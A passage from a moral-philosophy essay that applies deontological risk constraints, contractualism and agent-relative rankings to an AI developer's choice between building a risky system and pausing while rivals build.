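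Huemer answers with the case of a soldier who can end a war, and save many more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. With a threshold of 10%, the individualist rule absurdly forbids the shooting but not the bombing, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of living in the chosen city.

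The reply doesn't help a developer whose system might kill everyone. Each skier faces a separate risk, but building the system creates a single 5% chance that all eight billion people die. Each person's risk therefore equals the total risk, so a 2% threshold applied to either one rules out building the system.

The individualist rule also does not depend on how many people are in danger. With a 2% threshold, it would forbid a 2.1% risk to one person but could permit a 1.9% risk to the whole of humanity. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) make a similar point in *The Paralysis Argument*, using a button that brings a modest benefit but has a small chance of killing someone. If that chance is just below the threshold, and the person about to press the button learns that it might kill a million people instead of one, they clearly need to reconsider. A threshold that is reasonable for a risk of one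 death must therefore be far too high for a risk of eight billion deaths.

### Ten releases under a 2% limit

Suppose a developer plans to release ten systems, one after another, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The developer accepts risks of up to 2% per release, so each one passes. But the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If each release endangered a different city, the individualist could say that nobody faced more than a 1% risk. Here, all ten releases endanger the same people, who can reasonably object to the whole 9.6%.

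The natural solution is to apply the limit to the whole programme. Two releases carry a total risk of 1.99%, but a third would raise it to 2.97%. Huemer finds such running totals absurd in criminal trials, because a juror who had already convicted someone on slightly doubtful evidence would need stronger evidence to convict again. This objection is weaker for AI, because each release endangers everyone again, whereas a juror's trials usually involve different defendants.

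The developer might still object that the risks it has already survived are over. After two safe releases, the third carries only a 1% risk, the same as the first did. This is true, but a company that always reasoned this way could make a hundred releases, with a 63% chance of catastrophe, and never exceed its limit. The developer should instead count the combined risk of all the releases it still plans. After two safe releases, the remaining eight together carry a 7.7% risk, so the plan still exceeds the limit.

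| Rule | One release (1%) | Ten releases (9.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid any risk | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Forbid risks above 2%, judging each release alone | May be permitted | May be permitted |
| Forbid risks above 2%, judging the whole programme | May be permitted | Forbidden |
| Weigh the wrong by its probability | Permitted if the benefits justify a 1% risk | Permitted if the benefits justify a 9.6% risk |

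These figures assume that the risks are independent. If all ten systems shared one possible flaw that would appear immediately, a safe first release would prove the others safe, and the total risk would stay at 1%. But if each new system is more capable than the last, it may be dangerous in ways that earlier ones could not reveal. A developer that relies on its safe record should explain why its next system is similar enough to the earlier ones for that record to apply.

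Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends judging each choice separately. On this view, the marksman who can shoot the skiers individually makes two choices even if he uses one bullet, because he can decide each skier's fate independently. But if he can only kill both or neither, he makes a single choice, and the threshold forbids killing both. So he may kill both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive, but thinks defenders of absolute constraints have no better option.

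The alternatives look bad for them. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. A thousand people could then each run such a risk, and it is hard to see why one person couldn't do so a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a button. The button would save 10,000 people, but it would almost certainly kill somebody and would kill ten people on average. If pressing it is permissible, it seems arbitrary to forbid killing exactly ten people for certain to save the same 10,000. Tarsney would avoid this conclusion by resisting the step from a thousand separate choices to one, but a moderate could accept the conclusion.

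Tarsney's approach would permit a developer to make ten separate decisions to release one system each, but forbid a single decision to release all ten. A company could then avoid the constraint by refusing to plan ahead, which is a poor way to handle a dangerous technology. And a company that raises money and builds data centres for several generations of models has already made much of the decision about all of them.

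Companies with the same owner should also share one allowance, because otherwise a developer could give every release to a new subsidiary with its own 2%. A developer also can't make a single release acceptable by dividing up its risk on paper. If it lists five ways its system might cause a catastrophe and gives each a 1% chance, each is below the limit, but the total is still 5%. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) discusses this kind of difficulty under the name "partition sensitivity".

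### Where the limit could come from

A 2% limit on risk may seem as arbitrary as a moderate's threshold of a thousand lives. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold for risk from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Each has a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second can pay $2. It would be irrational to prefer the $1 ticket, even though it pays more if the coin lands heads.

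Tarsney applies this idea to someone who has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that day. The possible results, from best to worst, are keeping a promise, enjoying the game without having promised anything, painting unnecessarily, and breaking a promise. If there is a 50% chance that he promised, painting dominates. Both options have a 50% chance of turning out at least as well as enjoying the game innocently, but only painting offers a chance of keeping a promise. If the chance that he promised is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because going to the game has a 51% chance of turning out at least that well, while painting has only a 49% chance.

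By this argument alone, a developer could accept a risk of up to 50% of killing everyone. Tarsney concedes that this threshold is too lax for serious constraints, since a judge should not punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney means it only as an upper limit that everyone should accept, whatever stricter rules they add. The limit falls if the benefits are uncertain. If there is a one-in-three chance that the team will lose and spoil the day, it drops to 40%. The limit is also lower for a developer that isn't sure building would reduce the danger from rivals.

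If argument can't settle what level of risk is acceptable, somebody has to choose it, and the timing matters. A company that estimates its risk at 5% and then declares 6% acceptable has no real limit. Drink-driving limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but they restrain drivers because nobody changes them after a breath test. Anthropic and OpenAI publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, which helps, but each company can rewrite its own framework. It would be better for outsiders to set the acceptable level of risk before seeing the company's estimate. They should also check the estimate, since a company that can't raise the limit may be tempted to lower its estimate.

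### Weighing the wrong by its probability

A developer that weights the wrong by its probability gains nothing by splitting up its programme. The first of the ten releases adds 1 percentage point of risk. Each later release adds slightly less than the one before, because it happens only if all the earlier ones were safe. Together they add up to the same 9.6% that the developer would count if it judged the programme as a whole.

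In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach identifies another advantage of comparing options instead of testing each against a fixed limit. Suppose a developer has partly lost control of a system, and every remaining option exceeds the risk limit. One carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and another a 50% risk. A simple threshold rule forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

Lee-Stronach proposes two ways to compare risky options without giving up absolute constraints. One ranks options first by how well they avoid wrongdoing and considers other benefits only to break ties. Unlike the rule against all risk, this always permits at least one option. But it would make the developer pause to avoid imposing even a tiny risk itself, however much danger rivals would still pose.

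The other proposal caps the value of good consequences. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argued that defenders of absolute constraints can use ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that saving lives, however many, is never worth more than 100 points, and that killing an innocent person is worth -1,000. Then saving lives can never justify a certain killing, but saving enough people can justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone.

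With these numbers, the developer in the worked example should pause. Building would lose 50 points (5% of 1,000), while removing 10 percentage points of risk from rivals would gain at most 10 (10% of 100). Causing a global catastrophe should presumably lose more points than killing one person, which would strengthen the case for pausing.

But the cap is hard to defend when the whole world is in danger, because it implies that once an action saves enough people, saving another billion adds almost nothing. Lee-Stronach replies that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. If someone tortured a child to make society happier, we might give them little or no moral credit for the happiness. That seems right about the torturer, but people saved from a rival's catastrophe would gain just as much however the developer saved them.

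Some philosophers object to weighing wrongs by their probability because doing so counts only the harm that might occur. Someone who recklessly endangers another person may still have wronged them even if nothing happens. A developer that took a 5% risk with everyone's life might likewise have wronged people even if its system turned out to be safe. But not every risk can wrong people, because then it would be wrong to drive. Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers can appeal to such a system because most people both create and accept the risks of the road, whereas very few people decide what AI companies build.

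### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts the usual constraints faces a much larger problem, because even ordinary actions cause terrible harm by accident. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road. If one of them conceives a child that day, the delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and will prevent other deaths.

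On average, the shopper's trip may prevent as many deaths as it causes. But defenders of constraints think the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to provide equal benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the shopper to someone with a pair of magic dice that will either kill a person or save one, and pay a dollar for each roll. Defenders of constraints would say that we mustn't roll the dice. By the same reasoning, they should tell us not to drive to the supermarket, and to do as little as possible, because we would then merely allow most of the harm that followed. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and treat it as a reason to doubt the usual view of constraints.

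To avoid this problem, the philosopher James Lenman suggests ignoring effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that we have no good way to say which effects count as foreseeable. If we draw the line at a fixed probability, we get the wrong answer about the button that might kill a million people.

Another reply is that most of the harm comes about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms dealer shouldn't sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though the dictator will do the killing and could buy elsewhere. They also answer the objection that the chain of events is too tangled to count as doing harm. If pressing the button on a mysterious machine causes the death of an audience member, whoever presses it has killed that person, however complicated the mechanism inside. But the arms dealer and the person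 at the machine both know that somebody will die, so neither case shows that a shopper does wrong by setting off events that are just as likely to save any given person as to kill them. Unruh, in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), likewise holds that it matters whether an action raises anyone's risk.

The developer's 5% risk differs from the shopper's effects on the distant future. The developer has reason to expect this particular danger, can describe how it might come about, and has estimated how likely it is. It could also avoid the danger by not launching one product, while a shopper who wanted to avoid changing the distant future would have to give up almost everything. So someone can reject the paralysis argument and still hold the developer to a strict constraint. The argument also does little to help the developer choose, because thousands of people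 will drive to work whether their company builds or pauses.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising escape is to devote our lives to improving the long-term future, such as by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits might then outweigh the unforeseeable harms. A developer that builds to protect humanity from its rivals could describe its work this way, but its own system has a 5% chance of ending that future, and it would also have to count this against building.

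## When building lowers the risk to everyone it endangers

In ordinary cases, a constraint against doing harm forbids sacrificing one person for the sake of others, as Foot's judge would if he killed the innocent man. In the worked example, the people the developer endangers are the same people who benefit. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person has a 15% chance of dying in it if the developer pauses and a 10% chance if it builds. The developer could tell anyone it endangered that they would have been in more danger if it had paused. If this is a good enough answer for each of them, perhaps nobody has a complaint.

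The answer depends on ex ante risk, which is a person's chance of suffering harm as judged before anyone knows who will suffer it. Judging ex post means looking at who actually suffers.

### Replacing a rock on a bridge

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, argues that the reason against doing harm is much weaker when an action doesn't raise anyone's ex ante risk. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is very likely to fall on the traffic. The drivers were safe until she did so. Now suppose that a rock is already on the rail, and Ann swaps it for another that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann has killed someone whom the old rock would probably have missed. But she has not put any driver in greater danger, and Unruh thinks this makes the swap much easier to justify.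 (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Unruh's later paper the other way round, as if doing harm were harder to justify only when nobody's risk increases. This seems to be a slip.)

Unruh developed this condition to answer the paralysis argument. A trip to the supermarket satisfies it because the trip puts nobody in the distant future at greater risk. Unruh set aside more immediate dangers, such as running over a pedestrian on the way, so applying the condition to an AI developer extends it beyond the risks Unruh considered.

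The bridge example shows how the extension might work. Suppose the old rock has a 15% chance of falling, and Ann can't remove it but can steady it by wedging a second rock against it. This lowers the old rock's chance of falling to 5%, but the second rock adds a 5% risk. The drivers' risk still falls from 15% to 10%, and it is hard to see which of them could object.

They could object if Ann had a harmless wooden wedge in her car. Unruh suspects that people who dislike the original swap really think Ann should just take the rock away. Similarly, a developer that could make its rivals safer without launching a dangerous system of its own can't justify the launch by comparing it with doing nothing.

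MacAskill and Mogensen reject this use of ex ante risk, citing a case from Kamm. A town is considering buying an ambulance that will automatically run over anyone in its way if a greater number of patients on board would die if it stopped. The ambulance is more likely to save each resident than to kill them, but buying it still seems wrong.

Unruh replies that the constraint applies to each kind of harm separately, not to a person's prospects overall. A company whose product raises the risk of one cancer does harm even if the product lowers the risk of another by the same amount. The ambulance likewise makes people more likely to be run over, though it also gives them better medical care. But a town may buy another ordinary ambulance if it also trains its drivers well enough to keep the risk of ambulance accidents from rising.

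On this view, the developer has to show that its own catastrophe and its rivals' would be the same kind of harm. Suppose that building lowered the risk of losing control of AI from 14% to 7% but raised the risk of an engineered plague from 1% to 3%. The total would still fall from 15% to 10%, but the plague seems comparable to the first cancer, so the constraint would apply. It is odd for the constraint to depend on how finely we divide up the ways of dying. A simpler reply to Kamm's case is that the ambulance kills a pedestrian so that its patients can live, whereas human extinction would leave no survivors to benefit from other people's deaths.

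### What each person would choose

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right if we can justify it to every individual. It compares people's complaints one by one instead of adding them together, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) extended this theory to risky choices. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Frick measures each complaint by how an act affects a person's prospects before the outcome is known.

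In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand would die. Suppose full health is worth 10 points, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The second vaccine is then worth 9.99 points to each child on average, and anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose it. Frick concludes that we should choose it for all of them. We could truthfully tell every child that we had done what was best for that child when we decided.

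The developer could say much the same, since building raises each person's chance of survival from 85% to 90%. But the children who die in Frick's example die of the virus because the vaccine fails, so the example doesn't test a constraint against doing harm. In a closer case from Unruh, some doses of a vaccine are contaminated and will cause the disease. An officer with no time to test them orders a mass vaccination, knowing that it will almost certainly infect some people who would have stayed healthy. The order also seems permissible, which suggests that it is sometimes permissible to do harm when doing so improves everyone's chances.

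### Complaints about what actually happens

Defenders of the ex post view think complaints depend on how things turn out. Someone who catches the disease from a contaminated dose can complain that the officer made them ill, whatever their chances were beforehand.

Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures. Fifteen end in catastrophe if the developer pauses, and ten do if it builds. The developer's own system causes five of those ten. These five might all be futures in which a rival would have caused a catastrophe anyway, perhaps because both systems share a flaw. Building would then save everyone in five futures and kill no one who would otherwise have lived. But the five might instead be futures in which rivals would have done no damage. Building would then save everyone in ten futures and kill everyone in five others where they would have lived.

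The ex ante risks are the same in both versions, but in the second, people in five of the futures could truthfully say that a pause would have saved them. This complaint is serious, though the developer must choose before knowing which future it is in. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) argues that whether conduct harms others can't help us separate good risks from bad ones, and that those who think otherwise confuse ex ante and ex post views of the same conduct.

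Unruh applies each view to a different question, using ex ante risk to decide what we should forbid and actual harm to decide who should receive compensation. If two drivers speed in the same way and only one hits somebody, only that driver has to pay, but both had equally strong reasons to slow down. So if the developer's system caused a limited disaster, the victims could claim compensation even though building had improved their chances. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain such claims, so a developer that relies on Frick would need another reason to pay.

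Unruh adds that someone who expects such claims should take precautions, like improving safety or setting up a fund for victims. A fund would be useless after human extinction, so the precautions would have to focus on preventing extinction.

### Acting without consent

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, judging by the interests of people who already exist. In the worked example, we could think of the danger from rivals as the condition and building as the surgery.

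But a surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that would clearly improve the patient's chances. The exception is an emergency in which the patient is unconscious, because there is no way to ask. The developer can't rely on that exception when some of the people it endangers are objecting. Häggström, for example, writes in *Full speed ahead* as one of the people the AI race might kill, and he calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Jim's captives, by contrast, begged him to accept the captain's offer.

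The developer might say that everyone would agree to building if they were rational and knew the figures. But the residents in Kamm's case could also have rationally agreed to the ambulance, and buying it still seems wrong. Somebody might also have a good reason to refuse. They might rather face a 15% risk that governments still have time to reduce than a 10% risk that nobody can undo after the launch.

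Still, universal consent is too much to require. A patient who refuses surgery accepts the consequences alone, but one person with a veto over building could keep eight billion others at a 15% risk. If everyone had a veto, nobody could take even a tiny risk to save the world from a much larger one. It would be more reasonable to ask for approval from institutions that represent the people in danger, and to demand a larger and more certain reduction in risk when the developer lacks that approval.

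### People who face different odds

So far, we have assumed that everyone faces the same risks, but real people would not. A farmer on a remote island might survive a plague that a rival's system helped to create, but not a global takeover by the developer's system. Suppose someone would certainly die in the developer's catastrophe but has only a chance *s* of dying in a rival's. Their risk is 15*s*% if the developer pauses and (5 + 5*s*)% if it builds. These are equal when *s* is one half, so building raises the risk for anyone who would be more likely than not to survive a rival's catastrophe.

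The effect of building also depends on a person's age. If a pause delayed the danger by ten years, most people who are now 90 would die of something else first, so building would expose them to a risk they would otherwise have escaped. A child would have more to gain from building. People in other countries might also do worse if the developer used its system to defend hospitals and power grids at home but not abroad, because they would bear the full 5% risk from the system without getting all of its protection.

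Future people are harder to include because the developer's choice affects which of them will exist. A comment on *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* suggests that each possible person has only an extraordinarily weak claim in advance, since they will almost certainly never be born. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that doubts about adding up different people's claims conflict with longtermism, the view that we have compelling reasons to improve the far future. Comparing complaints one by one may therefore give little weight to the loss of all future generations. In the worked example, including that loss would strengthen the case for building, because building makes extinction less likely.

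### Who estimates the risk

The developer's risk estimates may be wrong, and a company that expects to profit from building has a reason to believe estimates that favour building. If its own system carried a 12% risk instead of 5%, building would bring the total risk to 17%, and everyone would be in more danger than after a pause. The people at risk therefore have reason to want an independent estimate, just as a patient would want a second opinion if the surgeon earned a fee for each operation.

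If complaints depended on what the developer believed, an overconfident developer could eliminate other people's complaints. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes measuring complaints by objective risk, not by the risk someone estimates from their evidence. That would solve this problem, but nobody knows the objective risk from a new AI system. A more practical test is whether well-informed outsiders with nothing to gain would also conclude that building makes people safer.

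Even a good estimate leaves some doubt. Unruh points out that someone like Sassan, who shoots the victim before another gunman does, can never be sure that the victim wouldn't otherwise have escaped. Likewise, a developer whose system caused a catastrophe could not be sure that its rivals would have caused one.

### A group whose risk rises

Suppose 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, would each have about a 27% chance of dying if a rival caused a catastrophe and a 93% chance if the developer caused one. Their total risk is then 4% if the developer pauses and 6% if it builds. Building still lowers everyone else's risk from 15% to 10%.

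Building now causes about 16 million more expected deaths in the smaller group and prevents 360 million in the larger one. Someone who considers only the number of deaths would still build, but building no longer meets Unruh's condition because it raises some people's risk. The developer would be endangering the smaller group to benefit others, which makes its choice much more like that of Foot's judge. Saving more than 22 lives for each one lost might satisfy a moderate constraint, but not a strict one.

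Frick's view still favours building. Each person in the larger group could complain that a pause adds 5 points to their risk, while each person in the smaller group could complain that building adds 2 points to theirs. But this comparison gives equal weight to risks the developer imposes and risks it fails to prevent. If risks it imposes count more than two and a half times as much as risks it fails to prevent, the smaller group has the stronger complaint.

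| View | Everyone's risk falls from 15% to 10% | A tenth of people's risk rises from 4% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Build | Build |
| Satisfy the strongest ex ante complaint | Build | Build (5 points against 2) |
| The same, but an increase the developer imposes counts triple | Build | Pause (5 points against 6) |
| Never raise anyone's risk | May build | Pause |

Comparing complaints one by one also ignores the size of each group. If building raised one person's risk by 6 points and lowered everyone else's by 5, then on Frick's view the developer should pause for that one person's sake. In one of Frick's own cases, the money needed to rescue a trapped miner could instead make the mine safer, reducing each future miner's risk of death from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped man if there were 100 future miners. But with 1,000, the safety work would save 20 lives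 on average, and he admits that his theory then "goes too far" and must be supplemented by other principles.

A further difficulty arises if nobody knows who belongs to the smaller group. Each person then has a one-in-ten chance of belonging to it, so everyone's risk is 13.9% after a pause and 9.6% if the developer builds. Building again improves everyone's prospects, so nobody has an ex ante complaint.

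Rüger thinks ignorance should not have this effect. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes a bystander choose between two options. The villain can shoot at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass would only crack, leaving each hostage inside slightly but permanently disfigured. If the bystander can see who is in the weak box, contractualists say to save that person. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement is 9.5 and escaping unharmed is 10, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then implies that the bystander should let the person in the weak box die, but Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should change the answer.

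If Rüger is right, a developer can't remove the smaller group's complaint by declining to find out who is in it. It should look for these people before launching and try to protect them, for instance by paying for shelters and emergency supplies. If that brought their risk back to 4%, building would no longer leave them in greater danger. Giving them money would not have the same effect because, as Unruh points out, people compensated for a harm have still suffered it.

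## Ranking the outcomes and working out the choice

Imagine that the heads of two rival AI companies agree on every fact in the worked example and share the moral view that people should care more about harm they do than about harm they leave to others. If asked whose system would cause the worse catastrophe, each will name their own company's. Their rankings differ because each is responsible for a different system. A farmer with no connection to either company may call the two catastrophes equally bad without making a factual mistake.

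### Where the two kinds of ranking come from

Thomas Nagel distinguished "subjective" from "objective" reasons in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" for them in 1984, and Nagel then adopted Parfit's terms. By Nagel's test, a reason is agent-relative if its most general form has to refer back to the person who has it. An example is "stopping this launch would prevent me from causing a catastrophe".

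A ranking can treat wrongdoing as bad in itself and still be agent-neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise violations of people's rights. Someone who holds this view could refuse to murder one person to prevent two deaths from disease, because only the murder would violate a right. But in the worked example companies would cause both catastrophes, so someone minimising violations would still build.

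In 1982, the economist Amartya Sen suggested that the value of an outcome might depend on who is evaluating it. Each person would still try to bring about the best outcome, but the outcome that is best from one person's position might not be best from another's. Sen asked why Othello, who killed Desdemona, should have to value what happened in the same way as someone who wasn't involved. He compared moral judgments to judgments about the beauty of Mount Everest. The mountain may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgments can be objectively true.

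Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, found this comparison unconvincing. The two viewers of Everest can both be right because different patterns of light reach them. But if a boy breaks his leg, his father and a neighbour are judging the same injury, and nothing comparable to the light explains how it could really be worse from the father's position. Regan also asked why each person should act on their own ranking if everyone else's is equally valid. If the father replies that the ranking is his, he only repeats what he needed to explain.

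### Whether a constraint is really a ranking

The philosopher Douglas Portmore thinks Sen's idea preserves the most attractive part of consequentialism, the claim that "it can never be wrong to produce the best available state of affairs". We can fit constraints into this picture just by saying that each person's own killings are worse, relative to that person, than a larger number of killings by others.

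Schroeder denied in *Not So Promising After All* (2006) that Portmore had achieved this, and broadened the criticism in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* (2007). Schroeder accepts that a separate ranking for each person can reproduce the verdicts of a constraint, while a single ranking can't. Suppose each of three people could prevent the other two from committing murder, but only by committing a murder. A single ranking might make it wrong for the first person to do so by treating that person's murder as worse than the other two combined. But the ranking would then imply that the other two ought to commit murder if that would stop the first, although the constraint applies to them as well.

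"Better relative to me" is hard to define. It can't mean "better for me", because obeying a constraint may leave me much worse off. Nor can it mean "better in my opinion", because everyone who obeyed a constraint would then be mistaken about which outcome was better. Schroeder points out that if it is only a technical term for whatever ranking gives the right verdicts, we could replace "good" with "orange". The resulting theory would be that each person should bring about whatever is most orange relative to them. This is the same theory, but nobody would find it attractive.

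Portmore and others reply that an outcome is better relative to a person if it is fitting for that person to prefer it, and simply better if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it. Schroeder answers that "everyone" includes the person under the constraint. If one murder is simply better than two, it must be fitting for that person to prefer the one murder, which contradicts the ranking that was supposed to forbid committing it. Portmore could say instead that the better outcome is the one an innocent bystander should prefer, but then it can be wrong to produce the better outcome, which Portmore hoped to avoid saying. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* argues more generally that if all our reasons for action come from the value of outcomes, there are no such constraints.

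A developer can use a ranking to work out what its moral view implies without settling this dispute, since even Schroeder agrees that a ranking can give the same verdicts as a constraint. But the developer still needs a reason, such as Quinn's argument about people's say over their own bodies, to give extra weight to catastrophes it causes.

### The calculation

Let *w* be the weight on harm that the developer does, where harm that it allows has a weight of 1. Each option's score is its weighted percentage points of risk, so a lower score is better. Building scores 5*w* + 5, and pausing scores 15. If *w* is 1, the ranking is agent-neutral, and building is better because it scores 10. If *w* is 3, pausing is better because building scores 20. The two options tie when *w* is 2, so the developer should pause if *w* is greater than 2.

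Rivals pose 5 points of risk whatever the developer does, so those points cancel out. The break-even weight is therefore the rivals' risk that building removes, divided by the risk that the developer's own system adds. In the worked example, that is 10 points divided by 5, or 2. The table changes one input at a time.

| What changes | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| The developer's own risk is 2.5%, not 5% | 4 |
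| The developer's own risk is 10%, not 5% | 1 |
| Rivals' risk after a pause is 9%, not 15% | 0.8 |
| Rivals' risk after a pause is 22.5%, not 15% | 3.5 |
| Building cuts rivals' risk only to 9%, not to 5% | 1.2 |

Below a break-even weight of 1, pausing is the better choice even if the developer gives its own harms no extra weight. The second and third rows show how much the choice depends on the facts. If one person thinks the true figure is 2.5% rather than 5%, and another thinks it is 10%, their break-even weights are 4 and 1, so they could make opposite choices even if they agreed completely about the ethics of killing and letting die.

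A pause that removes a barrier against rivals may count as enabling harm, and the developer might give enabling its own weight, *e*. If all ten extra points of rivals' risk are enabled, pausing scores 5 + 10*e* and is the better choice only if *w* is greater than 2*e*. With *w* at 3, the developer should pause if *e* is below 1.5 and build if it is above.

Sometimes only part of the extra risk counts as enabled. In the earlier example, where a company disabled its rivals' safety software, 6 of the 10 points came from disabling the software and 4 from the company's lost influence. Pausing this way is the better choice if *w* is greater than 1.2*e* + 0.8. But if disabling the software is as bad as doing harm, so that *e* equals *w*, this kind of pause is not the better choice at any positive weight. For a pause to be better, the company would have to leave the software running.

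A person can reasonably use different weights in different cases. Someone who agrees with Unruh that the reason against doing harm is much weaker when nobody's risk goes up might set *w* close to 1 in the worked example, but far higher for a company that endangered one town to protect another.

An absolute constraint rules out an option before anyone compares the scores, and it doesn't correspond to any finite weight. Even with *w* at 1,000, building would be the better option if the developer's own risk were 0.001%, because it would add 1 weighted point and remove 10. A constraint against imposing a risk above 2% would forbid building at 5%, whether the danger from rivals after a pause is 15% or 90%. On the weighted view, a danger of 90% would justify building unless *w* was at least 17.

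### The paradox of constraints

*The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes five people, each about to murder a different victim. Someone else could prevent all five murders, but only by killing a sixth person. A constraint against killing forbids this. If killing is so terrible, why must that person allow five killings rather than commit one?

Scheffler (1985) finds "a distinct air of paradox" in constraints like this. Philippa Foot tried to remove the paradox by questioning the idea that one overall state of affairs can be better than another. Scheffler replied that the puzzle doesn't depend on this idea, because we can still ask how it could be rational to forbid an act that would lead to fewer acts of the kind we object to.

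Defenders of constraints usually forbid committing one murder today even to stop yourself from committing five next year. Someone who only wanted to minimise their own wrongs should be willing to commit the one, so this can't simply be what those defenders want, though people commonly suspect it is.

The weighted score can differ from an ordinary constraint when a developer's action now would reduce its own later risk. Suppose a developer could launch a system now with a 2% risk of catastrophe, and use it to lower the risk from its own later systems from 6% to 3%. Launching scores 5*w* (2 + 3) and waiting scores 6*w*, so launching ranks higher whatever the weight, since a lower score is better. Someone who thinks we have a special duty not to do harm now might still object. Some defenders of agent-relative rankings therefore let the ranking depend on the time as well as the person. This problem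 doesn't arise in the worked example because the developer's own risk after a pause is zero. A company that plans to resume work later should add its future risk to the pause row.

Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends a version of the reply to the paradox that appeals to the agent's relationship with the potential victim. The sixth person can ask the would-be rescuer, "Why are you doing this to me?", while the other five have that complaint against their murderers. The refusal therefore respects a particular person's claim against the rescuer, and need not concern the rescuer's record. This reply fits the sixth person's case better than an AI catastrophe, in which the developer and its rivals would put the same people at risk. Those people could object to the developer endangering them, but also to its leaving them to somebody worse.

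Another reply appeals to everyone's moral standing. If it is permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, then each of us is someone whom others may kill for a good enough purpose. If it isn't, we all have a higher standing. Even the five victims have it, since their murderers wrong them. Bruns (2021) develops an account of this kind and treats the constraint as agent-neutral, since this standing matters equally whoever has it. This is the better answer to the charge about clean hands, because it gives the agent's own conduct no special value. But it leaves open how much safety people should give up for this standing. In the worked example, keeping the constraint adds 5 points of risk to everyone's life, and many people might reasonably prefer to be safer.

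The charge is most convincing when a developer hands the dangerous work to someone else. If *w* is 3, a 5% risk from the developer's own system scores 15, while a 14% risk from another company's system scores 14. The developer could therefore improve its score by paying a careless contractor to launch a system in its place, even though this would nearly triple the risk.

Regan raised a related problem about advice. Suppose each parent ought to favour their own child, and one parent asks another whose child to help. By their own ranking, the second parent should answer "mine", even though they know that the first parent ought to help the other child. Similarly, a developer with an agent-relative ranking might encourage a rival to take risks that the developer would refuse to take itself. The developer can avoid this by giving the full weight *w* to any harm that it pays for or encourages,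 as we would if we held Stringer responsible for the shooting he provoked.

### Two developers and the question of trust

Suppose there are now only two leading developers, and each believes it is the careful one in the worked example. If both build, each system carries a 5% risk. If both pause, a 1% risk remains from smaller companies. Each developer thinks that if it built while the other paused, the total risk would be 5%, all from its own system, but that if it paused while the other built, the risk would be 15%. The table gives the scores from either developer's point of view.

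| What the other developer does | Build, *w* = 1 | Pause, *w* = 1 | Build, *w* = 3 | Pause, *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Pauses | 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

An agent-neutral developer should do whatever it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to build, it should build too, because the total risk is then 10% rather than 15%. If it expects the other to pause, it should pause. Two developers that care only about the total risk can therefore end up with a risk of 10% or 1%, depending on whether they trust each other. Pausing is the better choice for each of them if the chance that the other will pause is above five-ninths, or about 56%.

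With *w* at 3, each developer should pause whatever the other does, so the risk falls to 1% without either having to trust the other. A smaller weight can reduce the need for trust without removing it. With *w* at 1.5, for example, a developer should pause if there is more than about a 28% chance that the other will too.

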